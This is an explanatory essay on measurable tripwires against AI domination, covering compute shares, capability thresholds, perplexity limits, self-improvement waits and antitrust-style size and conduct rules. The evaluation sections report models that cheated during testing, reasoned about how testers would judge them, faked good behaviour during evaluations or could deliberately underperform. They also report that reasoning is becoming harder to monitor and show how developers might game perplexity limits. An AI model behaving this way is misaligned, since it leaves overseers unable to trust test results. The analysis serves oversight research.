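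Renting makes it harder to measure each company's share of chips. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of the world's AI chips and rents a third of them to an AI company that owns 12%. The two have 30% and 12% if inspectors count by ownership, or 20% and 22% if they count by use. Neither method puts either company over 40%, but if they act together, they control 42%. A sensible rule would count a rented chip twice, once for the renter, who decides what it does, and once for the owner, who can cut the renter off. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, but this does no harm in a tripwire. The holders would also need a test for when two companies are allies, perhaps an exclusive contract or a large shareholding, though a company that anticipated the test could write its contracts to avoid it.

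Thresholds are harder to set for countries than for companies. Parrack puts America's compute advantage over China at about nine to one. At that ratio, the United States would hold less than 40% of the world's compute only if the rest of the world had more than the two countries combined, which it does not. A 40% tripwire for countries would therefore already be crossed when it was announced, while a higher one would look like permission for the United States to keep growing. A better rule might count each company separately while it remains independent, and combine a country's companies if its government takes control of their chips. Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. Under this rule, if either government pooled its country's compute, those companies would be counted together.

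The inspectors would also have to find hidden sites. Because so few firms make the chips, they could start from the makers' sales records, subtract the chips they have seen, and search for the rest. But chips smuggled through several front companies would appear in those records under the wrong name. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. In a world with 10 million H100s, an actor concealing 2% of them would have 200,000 chips, drawing roughly 280 megawatts with their servers and cooling, about a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the actor spread the chips over 20 sites, though, each site would draw 14 megawatts and look much like an ordinary data centre.

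The tripwire can still work despite errors of this size. Suppose inspectors put an actor's share at 40%, but they overestimated the world's total by 10% and missed hidden chips of the actor's worth 2% of the true total. The actor's real share would be about 46%, still below the 50% limit that the tripwire in the earlier example was meant to protect. But a single ruling on who controls a rented data centre could shift the actor's share by ten percentage points, and no reasonable margin would cover that.

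## Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies to what an actor's models can do, whereas a limit on chips or computing operations restricts the resources for building them. A capability threshold can therefore reveal a lead that comes from better algorithms, which a count of operations misses.

A capability tripwire specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it, a pass mark and a consequence for reaching that mark. For example, the ability might be breaking into well-defended company networks without human help, and the test might be a simulated network. The pass mark could be one success in ten attempts, and the consequence could be a ban on selling the model until its developer adds safeguards.

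The pass mark and the number of attempts in a test matter more than they seem to. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Yet a 10% success rate would be very useful to an attacker with hundreds of targets.

### The company frameworks

Anthropic published the first company framework built on capability thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a draft of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a common list of thresholds that included advising a non-expert on making and releasing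 a biological weapon, greatly strengthening a modest state's hacking operations, and automating AI research. A developer could work freely until a model had one of these abilities, and would then need suitable safeguards before going further. Nobody can safely test the biological weapons ability directly, so Karnofsky suggested using tasks that any model with the ability could also do. A model that failed them would almost certainly lack it.

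The three companies built their thresholds on the same plan:

| Company | Name of the thresholds | What crossing one requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels | Protection against theft and misuse that matches the level |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Stronger security, and a review of the safeguards before release |

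The companies have also found ways to handle unclear test results. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google DeepMind sets an alert value below each level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. All three companies have revised their frameworks since first publishing them, and each evaluates its own models.

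### OpenAI's "Critical" level in use

OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It reports its evaluations for each separately in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level.

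In expert-led testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). A skilled researcher may need weeks to find such a flaw in a well-maintained browser and as long again to turn it into a working attack, according to a Korean developers' forum's summary of the announcement, also called *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

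*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra about a month before its release because the model triggered safety protocols. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), the company then released a version limited to defensive uses and is opening the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

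The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside body, later checked the rating. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for AI models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new range as having stronger security controls and no deliberate way in.

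| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would do this less than one time in twenty. The range was easier than a real target in some ways, since nobody was defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

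AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, but no consequence depended on that conclusion. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI had launched the model with a Critical rating. The most concrete outcome was that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

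This worked fairly well as a safety measure. OpenAI found the ability, declared it and restricted access, and a government body confirmed the finding. But the restrictions apply to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI can still run the model without safeguards, and it chooses which defenders get the advanced functions. If an aspiring dominant actor responded to a dangerous capability in the same way, it would become one of the few organisations with unrestricted use of it. A thousand attacks like those on Zero Energy, at $168 each, would cost it $168,000. The ten holders would need a different consequence, such as access to the defensive functions for all of them.

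### Measuring a model by its surprise

Tests of particular abilities soon stop being useful, as Zero Energy did. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that doesn't depend on any particular ability.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by text it has not seen before. Testers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm of each, average them and reverse the sign:

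log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better. Suppose a piece of code has three tokens left, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.07, so the log-perplexity is 1.07 and the perplexity is 2.9. A better model that gives the same tokens 90%, 60% and 25% has a log-perplexity of 0.67 and a perplexity of 1.9.

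OpenAI tests its models on a set of its own code that it keeps out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. The last column below converts each into the probability a model would have to assign to every correct token to get the same score, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token |
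|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Start of the window Pachocki warns about | 0.70 | 50% |
| End of that window | 0.68 | 51% |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The required progress would be a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He leaves open whether the first limit should be 0.70.

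The limits concern safety, but they would have most of the parts of a tripwire for domination: a single number, a value everyone knows in advance, and a commitment to stop.

The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to OpenAI's data on 13 models released since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years. At the new rate, it would take less than five months, and 0.68 would follow about six weeks later.

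But the kink has more than one possible explanation. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary research progress arrived at once, along with the benefit of computing power that OpenAI had been using poorly. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and may soon flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

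Two broad capability indexes, ECI and MCI, do not show the break from trend seen in the perplexity data. Researchers at METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For a tripwire, the disagreement matters more than its cause, because a holder watching perplexity might conclude that the actor was advancing unusually fast while one watching an index might see nothing unusual.

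### Objections to a perplexity limit

Companies split text into tokens differently. If a second company's tokenizer split the three tokens in the example above into four, and its model predicted the whole text equally well, the total of 3.22 would be spread over four tokens and the log-perplexity would fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to the limit.

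OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They are right about the adjustment, since testers can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim complained that someone trying in good faith to reach a common rule wouldn't leave it to the others to explain why the rule is unfair. That is partly a matter of manners, but it would matter in a negotiation, because Anthropic could reasonably ask what else in the rule favoured its author.

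Progress after pretraining is a more serious problem for a perplexity tripwire. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although nearly three years separate them. In that time, developers taught models to reason at length before answering, which does not lower perplexity, so the tripwire would not have been triggered.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He examined how the scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, depended on perplexity and release date. The scores came from ECI, an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models as a whole, so about 52% of the progress would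 continue under a cap, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result may not hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed their developers to concentrate on later training. Ivanov also answered another criticism, that OpenAI's use of code exaggerates the gains of models trained heavily on code, by finding much the same result with web text and other data.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the problem that a model's perplexity depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose two models each choose between two options. One always puts 60% on its choice and is right nine times in ten, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.55. The other always puts 85% on its choice and is right only eight times in ten, but has a lower, and so better, log-perplexity of 0.51. Differences of a few hundredths, the width of Pachocki's window, may therefore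 be weak evidence of which model is better.

A developer could also game the measure, since a limit on perplexity would give it a reason to make its model score worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, which makes its perplexity infinite. A slightly subtler cheat would be to assign a one-in-a-billion probability to tokens that make up 0.5% of the text. That adds about 0.10 to the log-perplexity, enough to make a model at 0.68 look like one at 0.78.

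An auditor would catch either trick by looking at which tokens the model predicted poorly. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about changes that might be honest research. If a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once, or added data that happened to worsen the score, nobody could say for certain whether it was gaming the limit. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

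A limit on finished models would also let unused advances build up, as Lifland warned about limits on training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that this makes any limit on models a poor way to slow AI. He prefers compute caps, followed by delays before companies use a model. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI lets something build up: a compute cap leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a delay leaves unused finished models. The time gained may still be worth having. They would nonetheless like the limit to also cover algorithmic progress.

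Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems. He also noted that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since some of any text is unpredictable, and that a perplexity score does not correspond to particular dangers. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit would do more good than harm as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, although the post does not name one. They think such a body could easily assemble a shared test set. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, published the company's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks a complete regime would have to make up for loss's drawbacks.

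Accumulated unused advances are a bigger problem for the ten holders than for people concerned only with safety, because an aspiring dominant actor could stay at the limit for a year, collect every improvement and then use them all at once. At that point, the holders would have a record of full compliance and almost no time to act.

### Counting days instead of judging self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that American legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without meaningful human involvement. "Full" is very hard to specify. OpenAI's 2025 framework tries to define a Critical level of self-improvement. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An adjudicator would have to decide what counts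 as a generation, and could confirm by this sign that the threshold had been crossed only after months of very fast progress.

Amodei's speed limit replaces that judgement with a count of days. A company that finishes a stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. An inspector would need to know only when the company finished the model and when its researchers first used it. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would supply the second date, because they record which model each job ran.

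Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, roughly the length of two waits. The delays don't simply add up to 60 days per model, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a company has just finished model 1. Building the next model would take 120 days without model 1's help, and each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the previous one did. During the wait, the company keeps working with its older models.

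| Model | Finished on day (no wait) | Finished on day (60-day wait) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 133 | 173 |
| 4 | 169 | 227 |
| 5 | 193 | 264 |
| 10 | 234 | 364 |

The wait delays the company by only 20 days at first, because it can still do half the work for model 2 before model 1 becomes available. The delay grows as models arrive faster, and by model 10 the company is 130 days behind. Real companies would also need time and chips for training, so neither column is a forecast.

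Unlike a cap on each company's research share, the wait can help the holders by shrinking the leader's lead, even though it treats all companies alike. This works as long as the lead comes from AI speeding up its own development. Suppose a rival is 60 days behind the leader. With no wait, on day 234 the leader has model 10 and the rival has model 4. With a wait for everyone, the leader has model 4 and the rival has model 3.

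In the same table, a company that ignored the wait would finish model 10 on day 234, a week after an equally advanced competitor that kept to the rules had finished model 4. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it finished training it or which engineers tried it that day. The rule also needs to define which models count as stronger, perhaps by their perplexity, and whether asking a new model to check one line of code counts as using it to build the next one.

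### When the company under suspicion runs the test

The holders need public results, but companies publish most of theirs by choice. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its perplexity figures because they show competitors where it stands. After OpenAI published them, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. Another commentator, Nathan Calvin, suspected that a METR report on Anthropic had already contained equivalent figures before the company redacted it. Anthropic published its curve less than two weeks after OpenAI did, so publication can spread by example. But an actor whose figures had started to look alarming would have the strongest reason to stop publishing.

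Test results are also becoming harder to trust. In 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 partly by having AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review caught the model cheating many times, but also helped establish that it was probably not deliberately underperforming. METR's confidence in its findings rested partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become substantially harder to use for monitoring, according to InfoQ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how testers will judge it, and on models that fake good behaviour during evaluations.

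Better pretraining seems to make it harder to check whether a model is holding back. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the best ways to check whether a model is holding back, so the progress that brings an actor towards the limit also weakens the check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, that capable models are outgrowing METR's tests.

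Perplexity is probably less vulnerable to manipulation by the model, because testers score the raw model's text predictions before later training has given the model goals or a sense of how tests work. The company could still manipulate the score.

Unlike an honest company trying to find out whether its model is dangerous, an aspiring dominant actor may already know and may want everyone else to get the wrong answer. It could train a model to fail the relevant tasks, hand over a weaker version or withhold its best model from testing. AISI's results describe the two Astra models that OpenAI let it test. OpenAI's perplexity chart includes another, unreleased model, which AISI's test would not have revealed if OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it.

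The holders could run their own tests on whatever models the actor sells to the public, and nobody could stop them from publishing the results. The actor's private models are presumably at least as good, so the public ones set a minimum for its abilities. But Astra's public version has its cyber safeguards switched on, so a customer who tested its hacking ability might have underestimated it.

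## Market-share, lead and conduct thresholds

Compute and test scores indicate an actor's resources and capabilities, but the holders care most about its position relative to theirs. Competition authorities have attached legal consequences to relative position for decades. They aim to protect customers and rivals from powerful companies rather than countries from domination, but their experience shows how companies respond to a numerical threshold when they have money at stake.

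### Presumptions about mergers

The American antitrust agencies judge mergers partly by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's market share. If five companies have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the index is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives big companies extra weight, so the largest company here, with 30% of the market, contributes 40% of the index. A merger between companies with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab.

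Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the index and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. If the two smallest companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 300 to 2,550, so they would have to rebut the presumption. The further a merger exceeds the limits, the stronger the evidence the companies need.

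Both limits are somewhat arbitrary. The agencies adopted the 1,800 line in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and restored it in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The five-company market was over the line in 2009, under it in 2011 and over it again in 2023, although no company's share had changed. The 30% limit comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling on a bank merger in Philadelphia. The judges wrote that "we are clear that 30% presents that threat", without trying to name the smallest dangerous share.

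Economists still argue about whether these are the right tests. Wohlleben's *The Structural Presumption* (2025) found that a rule using only the rise in the index might better detect mergers that raise prices. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), kept the 2023 guidelines because guidelines "work best when there's some stability". Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need stable rules for a similar reason.

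Judges set a much higher market-share threshold for calling a company a monopolist than for blocking a merger. According to the trade site PPC Land, precedent generally requires more than 70–80%, and the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power below 75%. The higher threshold makes sense because a monopoly ruling can lead to a break-up, whereas blocking a merger leaves both companies as they were. The holders could do the same by inspecting an actor at 30% and cutting off its chips only at a much higher share.

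They should probably not copy the index, because it describes a whole market rather than one actor. If the leader in the example grew from 30% to 40% by taking 2.5 points from each rival, the index would rise by 375. If the companies with 20% and 15% merged to stand up to the leader, the index would rise by 600. Resistance could therefore set off a tripwire based on the index even if the leader had not grown.

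### Gatekeepers

Merger presumptions apply only when companies combine, so a company that grows from a 30% to a 60% market share by itself never triggers one. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is a closer model for a red line because it applies regardless of how a company grew. It puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses rely on to reach customers.

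The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and reach. The company must have annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and must offer the same service in at least three member states. That service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

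A company below these numbers can still be a gatekeeper. In June, the European Commission announced its preliminary position that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the numerical tests (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission pointed to their entrenched customers, the cost of switching and their AI tools, which have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider.

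This discretion makes the rule harder to evade but slower to apply. The Commission opened its investigations in November 2025 and planned to issue the decisions in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. It had not done so by 6 December, according to Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties would take full effect more than eighteen months after the investigations began. Ten holders facing an actor with a growing lead could not wait that long.

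### Who belongs in the market

Calculating a market share requires deciding which companies belong in the market. Suppose the five companies in the example make chatbots, and the biggest has 30%.

| Who counts as a competitor | Share of the biggest chatbot company | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The five chatbot companies | 30% | 2,250 |
| Only the three biggest, because the others cannot serve large businesses | 40% | about 3,420 |
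| All five, plus ten equal rivals that together are as large as the five | 15% | about 810 |
| All five, plus one search company as large as the five together | 15% | about 3,060 |

The chatbot company has the same share in the last two rows, but one market looks highly competitive and the other close to a monopoly.

The FTC lost its case against Meta over how to define the market. It sued in December 2020, alleging that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", partly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. Meta's share of time spent in that market was below 50%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*, and adding TikTok alone would have been enough to defeat the FTC. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the judge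 asked whether Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether it held one when it bought the two companies. By then, both its apps and its competitors had changed. A dominant AI company could gain a great deal from a five-year dispute.

The boundaries of the AI market are no clearer. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the fall in June. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a September estimate based on web and app sessions across six chatbots. ChatGPT almost certainly did not gain more than 30 percentage points over the summer, so the two figures must count different things. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) says Graphite has also stopped comparing AI search with search engines because it can no longer do so reliably.

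### Four things to count

Usage shows how many people rely on an actor, and so how much being cut off would hurt them. It is a poor measure of what the actor can do to the other holders. Revenue is easier to audit, but it leaves out any model a company keeps for itself.

Chip holdings are a closer measure of power, and Epoch AI estimates both who owns the chips and who uses them. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, which would be under a 30% limit. If the other four companies split their 46% equally and every other owner were tiny, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be about 1,150.

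Ownership leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Chips in use (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
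| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

The HHI for these shares is about 2,220, almost the same as in the textbook example. This market would count as highly concentrated under American merger law, but the market for chip ownership would not. The estimates are also rough, and Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind might have used anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million chips. If the low figure is right and the others' figures are unchanged, OpenAI's share is 31%, so an error in counting a rival's chips can determine whether a 30% tripwire is triggered.

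The fourth option is the actor's lead over the next best developer, measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models with published weights trail the best closed ones. A model's lag is the time back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. To measure one actor's lead, the holders could take the best score of any rival and look back to the day the actor first reached it.

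Ministers who could not interpret a test score would understand a nine-month lead. But a lag measured in time can grow simply because days pass. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. A tripwire at 180 days on Ergo's lag would go off on 6 December unless another American company published a better model first.

The lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lagged by 8–10 months on those with private data but 4–6 months on public ones. Companies can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may explain the difference. A seven-month threshold would be crossed on the private benchmarks but not on the public ones, so the holders would have to choose the benchmarks as well as the number.

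A lead of the same length can also matter more as progress speeds up. In the earlier example of a company whose AI helps to build its successors, a rival only 60 days behind ended up six models behind. A limit set in months would have to shrink as AI took over more of the research.

### Four weaknesses of size thresholds

A company's market share can fall just as it becomes more dangerous. Suppose a company with 45% of chatbot usage withdraws its best model from sale and uses it for its own research and planning. Customers go elsewhere, its share drops to 30%, and a tripwire threshold of 40% is no longer met. Raschka acknowledges that his lags have the same problem, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chip counts help somewhat because the company still needs chips to run a secret model, but they show only that it could be running one.

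Leads also grow and shrink. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the lag of open models peaked at nearly 10 months around December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap resets with every release cycle. The holders could ignore brief leads by requiring a 180-day lead to last another 90 days, but if rivals released nothing in that time, this rule would amount to a 270-day limit. They might do better to treat a long lead as a reason to inspect and base the response on something else.

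The dominant actor may be a government. A state that uses AI for policing and war has no market share, and the people who apply competition law may work for it. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Foreign adjudicators are one answer. Most of the gatekeepers the European Commission has designated, for example, are American. But the Commission has power over them because they want to do business in Europe. A government that wanted to dominate others might not care about access to that market, so the holders would have to threaten something it needed, such as chips or chipmaking machines.

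Finally, a size threshold can punish a company for making the best product. The other holders are often its competitors and would have a commercial reason to call it a menace. Competition law deals with this by letting companies rebut a presumption and by imposing duties on large companies without treating their size as an offence. European gatekeeper status can also end, as it did for Meta's Facebook Marketplace in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal*. But how a company won its lead matters less here than in an ordinary competition case, because a company that won it fairly could still abuse it later, or its government could seize its models.

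### Holding power and abusing it

European law allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids abusing it. American law similarly requires both monopoly power and illegal conduct to establish monopolization. This suggests setting AI tripwires on conduct, such as refusing an audit, hiding an internal model, or using AI to get around a court or an election.

Refusing an audit is the easiest of these to observe. Inspectors either get in on the agreed day or they don't, and the holders can all learn the result at once. Like Schelling's "no gas", the threshold is simple because there is no percentage to argue about. It also puts an actor with something to hide in a difficult position, because admitting the inspectors would expose the secret and refusing them would reveal that there is one.

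A hidden model is much harder to observe, and a whistleblower or an auditor with access to the company's computing logs would have to find it. A ban on undeclared models still helps, because the adjudicator would need to show only that the model existed and the company had not declared it, not that it was dangerous. The rule would need a minimum model size or score, or it would cover every abandoned experiment.

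An attack on courts or elections is close to what most people mean by domination. A workable rule might cover a government that postpones a scheduled election or uses AI agents to carry out an order its highest court has blocked. The rule is meant to detect when officials and soldiers can no longer stop such an order by refusing it, but by then the actor may already be too strong to stop. The rule could also be hard to apply when judges disagree about what a ruling requires, or when the government has replaced the judges.

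Size thresholds trigger earlier than conduct thresholds but raise more false alarms, as this invented example illustrates. Suppose one leading actor in ten is trying to dominate the rest. Such an actor crosses the size threshold 90% of the time and breaks a conduct rule 80% of the time. An honest actor crosses the size threshold 40% of the time and breaks a conduct rule 5% of the time. For each kind of actor, the two events are independent. As before, a holder gains 2 from successful resistance and loses 3 if it resists an actor that has done nothing wrong. The last column assumes that everyone joins and that resistance to a real dominator succeeds.

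| What sets off the tripwire | Dominators caught | Alarms that are real | Average payoff from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 90% | 20% | −2.0 |
| Conduct alone | 80% | 64% | +0.2 |
| Size and conduct together | 72% | 80% | +1.0 |
| Either one | 98% | 20% | −2.0 |

Size alone does not justify resistance, even with perfect coordination. Conduct alone barely justifies it, and only if honest actors rarely refuse audits. If they refused 20% of the time, perhaps because the inspectors worked for a competitor, only 31% of conduct alarms would be real. The holders therefore need audits that an honest company would accept.

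Requiring both gives the best result in the table, but an actor caught with a hidden model could then spend months arguing that its share was only 28%. The FTC similarly alleged years of illegal conduct by Meta and lost because it could not prove the monopoly.

A better combination would use size to decide who has to accept inspection, and conduct to decide when the holders resist. The EU already uses size this way in a second law, the Digital Services Act. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, whose search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of that function, submit to independent audits and give access to data. Under the combined approach, an honest company wrongly caught by the size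 threshold would face an inspection instead of losing its chip supply, so the holders could set the threshold low. The dispute over market share would also take place before anyone had to decide whether to resist.

The duties would have to cover the whole actor. The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that generates conversation, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026). Inspectors with that mandate could examine search results but would not be entitled to ask about an unreleased model.

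## Staying just below the line

Ten holders need a precise threshold to act at the same moment, but the actor can read it too. If they promise to respond when its share of the world's AI chips reaches 40%, it knows that 39% is safe. It may also conclude that they will put up with anything the line doesn't cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) raised this objection to American policy on Iran, arguing that a line at weapons-grade uranium, enriched to about 90%, implied that Washington would tolerate any enrichment below that level.

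### One slice at a time

*Salami tactics* means reaching a forbidden goal in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi described inciting his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

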